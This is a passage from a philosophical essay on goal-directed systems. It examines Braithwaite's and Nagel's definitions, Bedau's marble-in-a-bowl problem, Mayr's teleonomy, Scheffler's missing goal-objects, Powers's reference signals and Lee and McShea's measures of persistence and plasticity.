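Braithwaite's definition also applies to the blood-water system. If the circumstances are the amounts of water that an animal might gain or lose, the variancy is the range from −1.5 to 2.5, which is Nagel's range plus the small disturbances that need no response. Braithwaite could define the variancy without mentioning kidneys or muscles. A physiologist could find its limits by giving an animal different amounts of water and measuring its blood afterwards.

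Braithwaite's and Nagel's definitions give different results for a thermos flask. Wallenmaier uses the flask as an example of what he calls "pseudo-self-regulation", in which insulation keeps something steady without any active response. Coffee in a good flask is still hot at noon whether the morning was freezing or mild. Since many sets of circumstances lead to the same end, the flask is plastic with respect to hot coffee if Braithwaite's definition is taken literally. On Nagel's analysis, a cold morning is not a primary variation, because it would not cool the coffee much even if nothing else changed. No part of the flask has anything to compensate for, so the flask is not directively organized, which is closer to what most people would say.

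Nagel gets this answer by looking at how the parts work together. In his later lectures, as Okasha quotes him, a system is goal-directed "in virtue of the organization of its parts". Rosenblueth and colleagues, by contrast, proposed to ignore internal organization. An observer therefore has to know more before applying Nagel's definition. Someone who sees an animal's blood stay normal after a drink can add that case to the variancy. But to call it an adaptive variation, the observer must also know that the drink would otherwise have upset the balance, and that something in the animal changed to prevent this.

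Nagel's extra requirement also makes his account more useful when something goes wrong. Suppose an animal that once tolerated a surplus of 2.5 now tolerates only 0.5, while its lower limit is still −1.5. On Braithwaite's account, its behavior has become less plastic. Nagel's analysis of the parts indicates that the kidneys are no longer responding.

### What this adds to feedback

A system can have negative feedback and still never reach its goal, like the machine whose corrections were 2.2 times its errors. Its swings grow from any starting error except zero, so Braithwaite's variancy for settling at the target contains only zero, and the machine is not plastic. A machine that corrects half its error at each step is plastic because it approaches the target from every starting error.

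Like Sommerhoff's definition, Braithwaite's covers behavior without feedback during the act. A snake's strike, for example, is plastic because it can succeed against frogs in many positions.

Nagel's analysis also specifies which disturbances a system can compensate for, which parts compensate, and how far they can do so. For example, the house whose furnace responds to an outdoor thermometer is directively organized with respect to the weather but not to an open window. With an indoor thermostat, it would be directively organized with respect to both, up to the limit of the furnace's output.

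## Why is a marble in a bowl not pursuing a goal?

A marble in a bowl passes both of Nagel's tests. Its behavior is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point inside the rim, and persistent, because it returns there after someone flicks it. A damped pendulum also passes, because friction gradually brings it back to rest after gusts of wind disturb it. Bedau defines the equilibrium problem as finding a condition that excludes such systems but keeps those that hold something in equilibrium and do have a goal, such as the kidneys and muscles that regulate the blood.

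The resemblance goes further than ending up in the same place. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force on the marble is roughly

*F* = −*W* *x* / *r*,

where *W* is the marble's weight, *x* its distance from the bottom and *r* the radius of the bowl's curve. If the radius is 10 centimeters, the force is a tenth of the marble's weight at 1 centimeter from the bottom and a fifth at 2 centimeters. Twice the displacement produces twice the push in the opposite direction, which is how a simple controller corrects an error.

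### Accepting the marble

One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener came close to this when they counted a compass needle as purposeful, and some recent definitions of optimization do include the marble. Nagel rejected this response because the term "goal-directed" would then no longer distinguish some systems from others. Tugby suggests avoiding this problem by treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree, as Braithwaite and Nagel both did. The marble could then be less goal-directed than a homing missile, because it returns to the bottom only from positions inside the bowl.

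Nagel's reason does not rule out degrees of goal-directedness, since a property that everything has, such as temperature, can still be useful to measure. But the scale would have to rank systems correctly, and measuring the range of disturbances a system can handle does not guarantee that. A marble could rank above a thermostat, because the marble returns to the bottom of a deep bowl from any direction and any height up to the rim, while a thermostat with a small heater cannot keep a room warm on a very cold night.

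Bedau objects that counting all equilibrium systems as goal-directed would assign the wrong goal to faulty ones. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a bent strip and holds the room at 25, it is plastic and persistent with respect to 25 degrees, so 25 would be its goal. One can reply that the broken thermostat does now pursue 25 degrees, although its function is to keep the room at 20, which weakens the objection. The objection would also apply to any theory based on plasticity and persistence, even one that excluded the marble.

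### More variables and more forces

Most defenders of these theories have assumed that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals, so they have added a condition meant to exclude them. Bedau tested six such conditions and rejected them all. He distinguished deflecting forces, which move a system away from its supposed goal, from restoring forces, which bring it back.

The least demanding condition is that at least two variables, independent in Sommerhoff's sense, govern the system. An idealized pendulum fails this condition because only gravity governs it. A pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band meets it, because the band's length changes with temperature, which is independent of gravity. A pendulum hung from a balloon also meets it, because changes in air pressure make the balloon rise or sink, which slightly weakens or strengthens gravity (it is about 0.3% weaker ten kilometers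 up). Neither complication gives the pendulum a goal. The condition excludes only the idealized systems of textbooks. Nearly all real pendulums meet it, since air resistance and other things vary, and so does a marble in a bowl rocked by waves on a pond.

The temperature and the air pressure do not bring the bob back, so the next proposal is to require two independent *restoring* forces. The blood-water system has two, one from the kidneys and one from the muscles. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to its lowest point. The condition also seems too strict, because a steam engine with a governor has only one means of correction, the flow of steam.

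Perhaps a system pursues a goal only if its restoring forces are coordinated, which would rule out the marble because gravity and magnetism do not work together in any interesting sense. Bedau replies that this would also rule out the kidneys and muscles, since on the simplified account each responds directly to the water in the blood and neither responds to the other. A physiologist might answer that in a real body the brain controls both thirst and, through a hormone, how much water the kidneys retain, which looks like coordination. The body's regulation of water would then count as goal-directed, but the thermostat still would not, because its single furnace has nothing to coordinate with.

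### Woodfield's objection and Nagel's reply

Nagel did not count the pendulum as goal-directed because its deflecting and restoring forces are not independent. When the bob is 5 degrees to one side, the laws of mechanics determine the force that pulls it back.

Andrew Woodfield pointed out in 1976 that the condition Nagel added to persistence also excludes systems that work well. Healthy kidneys vary the amount of water they remove according to the size of the surplus. The system would not be persistent if they didn't, so Nagel's added condition contradicts persistence.

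Nagel replied in his 1977 lectures that the deflecting and restoring variables must be independent, apart from any dependence that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, in which a steam engine spins a pair of weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. While the governor is connected, the spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any speed can occur with any spread, because no known law of nature relates the two. Nagel added that if a law of nature did relate them, the system would not count as goal-directed.

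The word "known" makes the answer depend on what science has discovered so far, and Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel accepted this. Nagel had observed in 1961 that people before Newton regarded even the fall of heavy bodies as goal-directed. Still, it would be odd if a discovery in physics could change whether an engine has a goal. Nagel could have avoided this by referring to the laws of nature, known or not.

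### Does breaking the bowl refute Nagel?

On Tugby's reading, Nagel's condition appears to exclude the marble, because the laws of motion determine both the forces that displace it and the forces that restore it. Bedau argues that the marble and its bowl do meet the condition, because the marble's return depends on the structure of the system as well as on the laws of nature, as the engine's regulation did. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer comes back when pushed.

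Comparing a disconnected governor with a shattered bowl is not quite fair. When an engineer disconnects a governor, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, and the two can now vary separately. Shattering the bowl eliminates the restoring force rather than freeing it to take any value, because the force existed only where there was a slope. Nagel could have answered that we cannot tell whether restoring forces are independent by examining a system without one.

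But the argument is easily repaired by changing the bowl's shape instead of breaking it. On a slope of angle *θ*, the force along the slope is *W* sin *θ*, where *W* is the marble's weight. This force is about 9% of the weight if the side slopes at 5 degrees where the marble is, and about 77% if it slopes at 50 degrees. If the marble is on top of an upturned bowl, the force acts away from the middle. The laws of nature therefore allow very different forces at the same distance from the middle, and only the shape of the particular bowl determines which one acts. The bowl's shape has the same role as the engine's linkage, so Nagel's condition does not exclude the marble.

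Nagel might also have appealed to timing, since his definition concerned the values of variables at a single moment. Just after a long drink, the kidneys have yet to respond, although every part of the system is connected and working. By contrast, the force on a marble in an intact bowl always matches its position. The difference is real, but some passive systems also have a delay. Suppose that a pipe with a closed valve joins two tanks of water, one fuller than the other. When someone opens the valve, the flow takes a moment to build up from zero, and it may still be running when the levels are equal, so the difference in levels does not determine the flow at that moment. The levels still settle from any starting point and after any disturbance, but hardly anyone would say that the tanks were trying to equalize them.

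### The waterfall and the bridge

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that in a goal-directed system the causal connection between deflection and correction must not be simple and direct. This seems to give the right answer for the marble and the kidney. Bedau replied with a pendulum that has no goal even though its causal connections are extremely roundabout. A steel bob hangs from a rubber band under a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole apparatus hangs from the bob of another pendulum inside a gravity-free chamber. A waterfall outside drives the generator that powers the magnet. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band.

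This shows less than Bedau thought. The waterfall affects how strongly the magnet pulls and the traffic affects the length of the band, but neither is a step between the bob's displacement and the pull that returns it. If someone pushes the bob aside, nothing has to happen at the waterfall before the bob swings back. In the blood-water system, the surplus has to change something else, which then changes what the kidneys do. Van Gulick's condition still holds if it concerns the path from the disturbance to the correction and not the number of causes in the background. But it also needs to specify what has to lie along that path, since a longer series of pushes would hardly be enough.

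### Energy, sensing and signals

Perry requires that the correction use energy held in reserve. This would exclude the marble, which rolls back using the energy that someone spent pushing it up the side. A power supply alone cannot be enough, because Bedau's electromagnet has one and does not pursue a goal.

Perry's version is better, but it seems to count stars as goal-directed. If the core of a star like the Sun contracts a little, it gets hotter, hydrogen fuses faster, and the extra heat makes the core expand and cool. If it expands too far, fusion slows and the core contracts again. The star uses its own fuel to cancel a disturbance, but few people would say it aims at a steady temperature.

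The star also has a kind of negative feedback. This is awkward for another proposal Tugby describes, that goal-directed systems must contain a negative-feedback mechanism. But Tugby adds that such mechanisms have something like a detector, and the star does not.

William Powers made sensing central to his account of purpose. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. He measured the strength of control by "loop gain", which is the change in output per unit of input multiplied by the change in input per unit of output. If the loop gain is −*G*, the fraction of a disturbance's effect that remains is

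1 / (1 + *G*).

In his experiments, people moved a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer disturbed the bar. *G* was typically at least 30, so no more than about 3% of the disturbance remained.

A spring can resist a disturbance equally well. Suppose a platform on a soft spring sinks 31 millimeters under a load. Adding a second spring, thirty times as stiff, reduces this to 1 millimeter. The second spring gives a loop gain of −30, so loop gain alone does not distinguish control from mere settling. Powers's full account also requires an internal reference signal. A person can change this signal by deciding to hold the bar slightly above the mark, while using the same eyes, hand and stick.

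One way to test whether a system relies on sensing is to try to give it a false reading. A match held under a thermostat can make it turn off the heating in a freezing room. If the belt that drives a governor slips, the arms drop and the steam valve opens, even though the engine is running too fast. In both cases the correction depends on a signal, a separate state that normally varies with the controlled quantity but can change independently of it. Nobody can give the marble a false reading of its position, because the force on it depends on where it is. The same is true of the magnetic pendulum, the two tanks, the springs and the star.

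Requiring a signal does not exclude every system it should. The rock with two layers that cancel each other's expansion would go wrong in a similar way if someone heated only one layer, but it has no separate source of energy for its response. Requiring both a signal and a separately powered response would exclude the rock, the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums, but include the thermostat, the governor, the torpedo and the kidney.

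The Earth is a harder case. When the climate warms, heat and rain break down certain rocks faster. This removes carbon dioxide from the air and, over hundreds of thousands of years, cools the planet. The Sun supplies the energy. The process can also respond to a false signal, since newly raised mountains can speed up the breakdown of rock and cool a planet that was not too warm. It therefore seems to meet the combined condition, and geologists call it a thermostat. Anyone who denies that the Earth has been pursuing a steady temperature has to identify another condition that it fails to meet.

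### Behavior that a program runs

Mayr would answer that the marble has no program. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 without defining it strictly. Okasha explains that its purpose was to separate the goal-directedness of organisms from discredited kinds of teleology, such as the idea that evolution follows a plan. Mayr restricted "teleonomic" to processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program, and he called processes that reach an end simply by natural law "teleomatic". For example, hot iron cools until it has used up its potential to change, and a falling stone stops when it hits the ground. Like these processes, the marble's descent has an endpoint but no goal.

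Mayr thought the essence of goal-directed behavior was a mechanism that starts it, not negative feedback, which makes the behavior more accurate. Part of a program can also be learned. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow a parent, but it learns after hatching which object to follow.

This distinction is only as clear as the notion of a program. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels argued that if a program is what makes an outcome predictable, a released stone is programmed to fall. Mayr replied that, by this reasoning, a falling stone that kills someone in the mountains was programmed to kill. This reply is weak because Engels could say that the stone was programmed only to fall. Mayr had a better answer to Nagel's similar argument about radioactive decay, pointing out that every lump of uranium decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique.

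But a bowl's shape can be specific too. Mayr's definition of a program allows the information to be "prearranged" instead of coded, and a potter who shapes a bowl so that marbles collect in the middle has prearranged something. Mayr at first counted loaded dice as teleonomic, but later excluded artifacts. A loaded die tends to settle with its heavy side down for much the same reason that a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. To exclude both, he would have to rely on the word "coded". His definition also uses the word "goal", so it cannot explain what a goal is.

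Nagel's other counterexample was the knee jerk, which looks programmed but pursues no goal. Mayr answered that some reflexes are teleonomic, such as blinking when something approaches the eye. He thought the knee jerk might be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as heart sounds are irrelevant to the heart's work. This is plausible, but inherited wiring produces both reflexes, so Mayr was distinguishing them by whether they are useful.

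Okasha doubts that genes are literally programs and suggests that goal-directed systems may instead share an inner state that represents the goal. This state is close to Powers's internal reference. A marble has nothing like it, but it is hard to show that a growing embryo or a kidney does.

### Does someone have to benefit?

Bedau thinks the marble is not pursuing a goal because its behavior lacks value. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and people benefit from a well-regulated steam engine, but nobody need benefit from a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl. To test this, he imagines a creature whose organ of balance contains a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and which keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. He also imagines people using a marble and bowl to measure how stable a surface is. In both cases, he argues, the marble moves as before but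 now has a purpose. Being part of a larger system would not by itself give the marble a purpose, since a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

But the marble seems to have gained a function. The goal of staying upright belongs to the creature, and the marble contributes to it as the metal strip contributes to a thermostat. Tugby notes that coat pegs and fridge magnets perform functions when people use them but are too simple to pursue anything. Bedau is right that the organ and the measuring instrument are at least parts of goal-directed systems, but it does not follow that the marble needed a beneficiary to have a goal of its own.

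There also seem to be goals that benefit nobody. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that, contrary to its designer's intentions, is organized to kill innocent people. To someone fleeing it, the weapon is pursuing its victims as plainly as a torpedo pursues a ship. Bedau allows that a system need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. This explains how a thermostat in an abandoned house can have a goal, but not how the weapon can, because nobody wanted it to kill those people. Bedau could reply that someone wanted the weapon for another purpose, but then the value would belong to that purpose and not to the goal the weapon pursues.

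Some philosophers would object to any such account because they think nature, as science describes it, contains no values. Bedau answers that he needs only the idea that some things are good for an organism, not moral values such as justice. For example, people can find out by investigation that water makes a plant healthier. This reply seems reasonable.

It is hard to decide which things can benefit. Water also keeps a vortex going in a draining bathtub, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. He leaves it to a theory of value to explain why a plant does. A natural explanation is that the plant's parts work together to keep it alive, but this comes close to saying that the plant is goal-directed. Bedau accepts that value and purpose may turn out to be defined in terms of each other, and argues that a theory of each could still be informative.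 But his account replaces the question of how a kidney differs from a marble with the very similar question of how a plant differs from a vortex.

Requiring value does not exclude the Earth's regulation of its temperature either, since a steady climate has been good for almost everything alive. This does not refute Bedau, who offers value only as a necessary condition, but he would still need another condition to exclude the Earth. History is an obvious candidate. Kidneys spread partly because earlier kidneys regulated their owners' blood, while nothing comparable explains why rocks break down faster in the heat. But a historical condition would also exclude a torpedo assembled by chance in a scrapyard explosion, even while it was following a ship.

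## How can a system seek what does not exist, and which outcome is its goal?

A condition that excluded the marble, the star and the Earth's climate would settle which systems have goals, but not what those goals are. Most people overlook the second question when a torpedo hits its ship, but it becomes obvious when behavior achieves nothing. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties about such cases. The first is that people sometimes look for things that do not exist. The second is that behavior that leads nowhere often fits several goals equally well, and this sharpens Taylor's earlier worry about how to identify a torpedo's goal.

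### The philosopher's stone

For centuries alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone, which they believed would turn ordinary metals into gold. There is no such stone, so it could not have sent signals to correct their search. According to Lee and McShea, Scheffler used this problem of the "missing goal-object" against theories that rely on negative feedback.

Without such signals, the alchemists' search is not what Rosenblueth and colleagues called "teleological" behavior. It is not purposeful in their wider sense either, because that requires a final relation to some other object, and here there is none. An alchemist could also watch each experiment and adjust the next one in response, so it would be strange to class the work with purposeful behavior that lacks feedback, such as a snake's strike.

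Braithwaite did not require signals, and his theory handles cases where the goal is merely absent. A rat may run to the center of a maze even if an experimenter has secretly removed the food. Its behavior can still count as directed at food, because it would have found some in many other circumstances. But there are no circumstances in which the alchemist would find the stone, at least while the laws of chemistry stay as they are. The variancy for finding the stone is empty, so on Braithwaite's definition the search is not plastic with respect to finding it.

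In 1984 the philosopher Douglas Ehring used impossible goals to argue against Nagel. As Lee and McShea summarize the argument, Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust its parts until it finds a combination that achieves the goal, but no combination achieves an impossible goal. For example, people tried for more than two thousand years to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. A proof in 1882 showed that this is impossible. In Nagel's terms, no values of *B* and *C* would have produced *G*, so nobody who tried was directively organized with respect to squaring the circle.

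Ehring's argument seems to succeed against Nagel's definition as written. One could defend Nagel by saying that these people were pursuing something possible, such as completing a particular drawing, but that would not explain why they threw the drawing away when the two areas turned out to differ slightly.

### The dog in the cave and the cat at the mousehole

Braithwaite's theory allows for occasional failure, but Scheffler considered behavior that never succeeds. In one of his examples, which Tugby retells, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, and nobody ever opens it. If a goal has to be something that similar behavior has achieved, and no dog has ever got out of a cave this way, the pawing has no goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories and complained that they ignore the large amount of behavior that never reaches its goal.

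Braithwaite could answer by counting successes that *would* have occurred in other circumstances. If someone had opened the door, the dog would have left. But Scheffler pointed out that this answer produces too many goals. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it, but if a bowl of cream had been within reach, the cat would have got the cream. Cream would therefore count as a goal of the crouching just as a mouse does.

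Measuring the degree of plasticity does not help identify the goal and may even favor the wrong one. Suppose a mouse could run in any of ten directions and the cat would catch it in six of them, while the cat would reach a bowl of cream in any of ten places. The variancy is larger for the cream because it stays where it is put.

Tugby gives a more familiar example, a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby stresses that the problem goes beyond our inability to tell which. If having a goal is only a matter of behaving in a certain way, and the behavior fits all three, there is no fact about which one the baby wanted.

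The cream is probably less of a problem than Scheffler thought. The cat would have reached it just as easily lying down or walking about, so crouching at the hole contributes nothing to getting cream. Crouching quietly would help it catch a bird, but facing the hole would not. Comparing what would happen with and without a particular action therefore rules out both the cream and a bird as the goal, without mentioning the cat's intentions. It does not rule out a young rat or any other small animal that comes out of the hole, because crouching there would work as well for catching them as for catching a mouse.

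### What would have happened

Defining a goal by what would have happened raises difficulties that Tugby has compared with those of defining fragility as a tendency to break when struck. In one of Tugby's cases, a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner will offer it salmon the moment a mouse appears. The cat would take the salmon and let the mouse go, so it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is waiting for one. Nissen had earlier imagined someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

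Andrew Woodfield considered repairing the definition to require that the behavior would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles. But nobody could list every obstacle in advance. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, a cat meets the requirement for flying to the moon as well as for catching a mouse, because it would do either if nothing prevented it.

The salmon seems a weak objection to a theory that considers many circumstances together, as Braithwaite's does. A cat distracted by salmon on one occasion would still catch the mouse on most others. Ehring's bird of prey is harder to answer. It systematically misjudges its strike and generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. Like the gun that always missed by 5 degrees, it produces the same wrong result in nearly every circumstance, so if we counted outcomes, we would conclude that wounding is the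 goal. What the bird does next would be better evidence. Russell noticed that an animal usually stops when it has reached its goal, so if the bird keeps attacking a wounded rabbit, wounding the rabbit was probably not its goal.

Tugby also asks whether facts about what the dog would do determine its goal, or whether its goal determines what it would do. Only the first would suit someone trying to explain goals in other terms. There is a third possibility, at least for a torpedo, whose sensor, circuits and rudder determine how it would respond if the ship turned. An engineer can describe these parts without mentioning a goal. Tugby thinks it far from obvious that this kind of account can succeed in general, and he proposes that goal-directedness may be a real property of certain systems but impossible to define in non-teleological terms. That would remove the need for a definition, but it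 would not help anyone determine whether the baby wanted milk.

### Is a goal an object or a state?

One reply to the problem of the missing goal-object is that a goal is a state of affairs, not an object. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating in a cold house, its goal of a warm room does not exist yet, but it responds to the cold air that is already there. Similarly, the alchemist's goal is to possess the philosopher's stone, and he can be guided by the fact that his latest powder has left the lead unchanged.

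This answers the objection about signals. In one sense, every goal state is missing while a system is still working toward it.

But treating goals as states does not establish which state is the goal. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 40 degrees in a house that the furnace can heat only to 25. The furnace runs all day, exactly as it would if the setting were 30 or 50. The room's temperature and the furnace's behavior are the same in all three cases, and only the position of the dial differs.

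### Powers's reference signal

Some theorists concluded that the goal must be inside the system. In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed that a feedback system works by comparing its situation with an internal representation of its target. In a thermostat, that representation might be the position of the dial. William Powers had based a theory of human behavior on a similar comparison in a 1973 book, between what a person senses and an internal reference signal.

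Powers thought that psychologists had missed this because of a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The diagram shows the reference signal entering the system from outside and labels it "input", since the user of a machine decides what it should do. Psychologists mistook this input for a stimulus. Powers argued that in living things the reference signal comes from within, and that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

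This explains the alchemist's search fairly easily. His reference might specify an experience, such as seeing lead turn to gold at the touch of a powder. He never has that experience, but he can compare each result with it and keep trying. The reference doesn't have to correspond to anything outside him.

Because an observer cannot see a reference signal, Powers devised a test for what a system is controlling. The experimenter picks a quantity, disturbs it, and works out how much it should vary if the system does not oppose the disturbance. If the quantity varies much less than predicted because the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the system may be controlling it. The experimenter then prevents the system from sensing the quantity, which should make the control fail.

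In one experiment, a person watched four cursors, short bars of light that moved up and down side by side on a screen. A computer disturbed each cursor independently. The person had one control stick, which moved cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and cursors 2 and 4 in the other. Powers asked the person to choose any cursor and hold it steady.

Suppose that the stick alone would give a cursor's position a variance of 4, and that the disturbance alone would do the same. If the two are unrelated, the variances add up to 8. An actual variance of 0.1 would be good evidence that the person was using the stick to cancel the disturbance to that cursor. Powers turned this comparison of actual and expected variance into a score, with 0 for no control and lower numbers for greater stability. A controlled cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The other three scored between −1 and 1 in short runs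 and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, while covering the other three made no difference.

The correlation between the stick and a controlled cursor was normally below 0.1, because the person's movements canceled almost everything that would have moved the cursor. The correlation for the other cursors could be as high as 0.8, so choosing the cursor that moved most closely with the stick would have identified the wrong one.

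Powers then asked people to hold steady some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Many were baffled at first, but most eventually saw that they could keep cursors 1 and 4 level with each other while both wandered up and down, keep three cursors in a straight line, or keep three at a fixed angle. Powers counted 16 quantities that a person could control, including the four single positions, but only one at a time, since the stick moved in only one dimension. Every movement of the stick affected all 16, yet the test could show which one the person was controlling.

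This is a substantial answer to Scheffler. A single observation of the stick's movement is consistent with many goals, but an experimenter can eliminate most of them by disturbing one thing at a time. A similar test could be done with the cat, for example by moving the smell and sound of mice to another hole and seeing whether the cat moves too.

The test has a serious limit, because it identifies what a system controls by its success in controlling it. By this test, the patient with purpose tremor would seem not to be trying to bring the glass to the mouth, and the alchemist would seem not to be seeking gold, since his results never come any closer to it. Powers's theory allows these people to have goals, but his test cannot detect those goals. An investigator would have to ask them, examine their brains, or infer the goal from other occasions on which similar behavior succeeded. Scheffler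 said Braithwaite had to rely on this last method.

### Does this bring the mind back in?

The cyberneticians had hoped to explain purpose without assuming a mind, and critics suspect that internal representations bring the mind back in. Woodfield accepted something like this, since he took the human case as basic. On his view, a person has a goal by wanting something and so having it in mind, and people extend the idea to machines and simple organisms by analogy. Like Taylor's account in terms of belief and desire, this makes the alchemist and the would-be circle-squarer straightforward cases. But a theory that starts with wanting does not explain wanting, and an analogy with a mind may not be precise enough to establish what a thermostat's goal is.

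Powers's reference signal looks more promising because it can be an ordinary physical setting, but it is less clear what makes the setting stand for one temperature and not another. The thermostat with the bent strip is set to 20 degrees but holds the room at 25. In his experiments, Powers took the reference value to be the value of the sensed quantity when nothing disturbs it, which would make the faulty thermostat's reference value 25 degrees. This is a good way of measuring, but it again infers the goal from the behavior. It would also give a reference value to a weight hanging from a spring, since the weight returns to the same position after being disturbed.

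If the dial represents 20 degrees even while the room stays at 25, something must make the representation wrong. According to Garson, most attempts to explain in natural terms how one thing can represent another rely on the notion of function. On these accounts, a misrepresentation is rather like a malfunction. But Nagel explained a part's function as its contribution to a goal. Someone who accepted all of this would explain goals by representations, representations by functions, and functions by goals.

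One way out of the circle is to explain functions by past selection or design without mentioning goals. The dial then represents 20 degrees because the manufacturer made it to bring the room to 20. On this account, a system's goal cannot be found entirely in its present behavior and mechanism. But the account does not put a mind inside the thermostat, so the charge of mentalism is too strong if it is meant to cover every theory of representation.

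### Markers and mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, try to describe goal-directed behavior without assuming that the system represents a goal. They argue that an action starts and stops in response to a "marker", a physical sign that the object of the action is present or that it is time to stop, and not in response to the object or the goal itself.

Blood clotting is the main example. Platelets, the blood cells that begin a clot, cannot detect a wound as such. They respond to a marker of one, a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that blood touches when a vessel tears. Markers can also stop a behavior. Food can take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues were nourished would overeat enormously. Several markers, including a stretched stomach, end the meal much sooner.

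An animal can pursue something that is not there because it responds to markers of what it seeks. In experiments without live prey, toads approached a strip of material that moved lengthwise, as a worm does. The toads were seeking food, but they responded to a marker for food when there was none. Hill and colleagues think the possibility of such mistakes is essential to goal-directedness. An action can come too late, continue too long or have the wrong object, and so fall short of what the organism needs.

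Hill and colleagues also use this to answer an objection that the philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy made to Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells as persistently as it attacks infections, so Nagel would apparently have to call destroying those cells its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections. The immune system attacks the wrong target because the body's cells carry molecules that it cannot distinguish from markers of infection.

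Most biologists would agree, but the reply depends on already knowing that the immune system's goal is to fight infection. Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have certain survival goals, such as nourishing themselves and avoiding predators, and judge actions by these goals. Their formal definition of a marker also refers to behavior already directed at a goal. This is reasonable for their purpose of describing goal-directedness before looking for its causes, but it does not give Braithwaite or Nagel a way to discover a goal from causal facts alone.

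Hill and colleagues' definition does not cover the philosopher's stone either. A marker must be a feature of its object or something that regularly accompanies it, and the stone has neither because it does not exist. Their account of how birds build nests and learn songs comes closer to explaining how a system can seek what does not exist. A bird cannot respond to a finished nest while it is still building one, so they argue that it must work to an internal standard. They find evidence of such a standard in young male zebra finches, which practice their fathers' song thousands of times. Certain neurons that release dopamine are more active when an attempt is closer to the father's song. Such a standard is very similar to Powers's reference signal, and it is hard to see how the account could explain the pursuit of nonexistent goals without one.

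### Outcomes that always occur together

An experiment cannot separate outcomes that always occur together. In a pond, a frog that snaps at small dark moving things gets flies. Biologists can separate swallowing such things from getting food by offering the frog dark pellets, which it also snaps at. This shows what the frog responds to, but not what it is trying to get. Its goal could be to swallow small dark moving things, in which case it has succeeded, or to get food, in which case it has made a mistake. The frog would snap at the pellets in either case. Hill and colleagues would choose food, because food is what makes the response useful to the frog, but that is a judgment about what the frog needs, which further trials with pellets would not confirm.

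Some outcomes can only occur together. Imagine two machines that each keep three pegs in a regular triangle. One measures the sides and moves the pegs until the sides are equal, while the other uses a protractor to do the same with the angles. A triangle with equal sides always has equal angles, and vice versa, so an experimenter could not tell which of the two a machine was aiming at by disturbing the pegs. The experimenter could find out which quantity each machine senses, because a faulty protractor would cause errors only in the machine that measures angles. But a system's goal may differ from what it senses. For example, an animal may sense that its stomach is stretched when its goal is a nourished body. Similarly, the machine with the protractor may be aiming at equal angles, or it may be aiming at equal sides and using the angles to check them.

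## Is goal-directedness a matter of degree, and is it in the system or in the observer?

An observer can measure how well a machine restores an equilateral triangle without knowing whether it is aiming at equal sides or equal angles. Braithwaite and Nagel both allowed that systems could be more or less goal-directed, but neither offered a way to calculate the degree from an animal's recorded movements. Lee and McShea postponed the search for a definition and proposed separate measures of persistence and plasticity.

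### Two measures

Persistence, on their account, is how much more often a system moves toward its goal than it would by chance. If *G* of its *N* moves bring it nearer the goal, and a system moving at random would get nearer with probability *R*, then

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

On an open line, half of all random moves go the right way, so *R* is 0.5. If 62 of a system's 100 moves go the right way, its persistence is (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.24. Random movement would score 0, and a system that always moved the right way would score 1.

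The surroundings can change *R*. At the edge of a grid, a system might have three moves, only one of which leads toward the goal, so *R* is 1/3 and the same 62 good moves give a persistence of 0.43. In a corner, every available move may lead toward the goal, making *R* 1. Persistence is then undefined, because a system moving at random would do just as well.

For plasticity, Lee and McShea measure how much longer the journey becomes when it starts further away. They group journeys by starting distance, take the median path length in each group, and fit a straight line to the medians. If *S* is the slope of that line, plasticity is

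*Q* = 1/*S*.

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If a system's journeys from 10, 20 and 30 centimeters away have median lengths of 20, 40 and 60 centimeters, its slope is 2 and its plasticity is 0.5.

### Bacteria in a channel

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to other researchers' recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel. The channel had a reservoir at each end, only one of which contained a chemical that attracts the bacteria. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Its runs last longer when the concentration is rising, so it drifts toward the attractant without steering.

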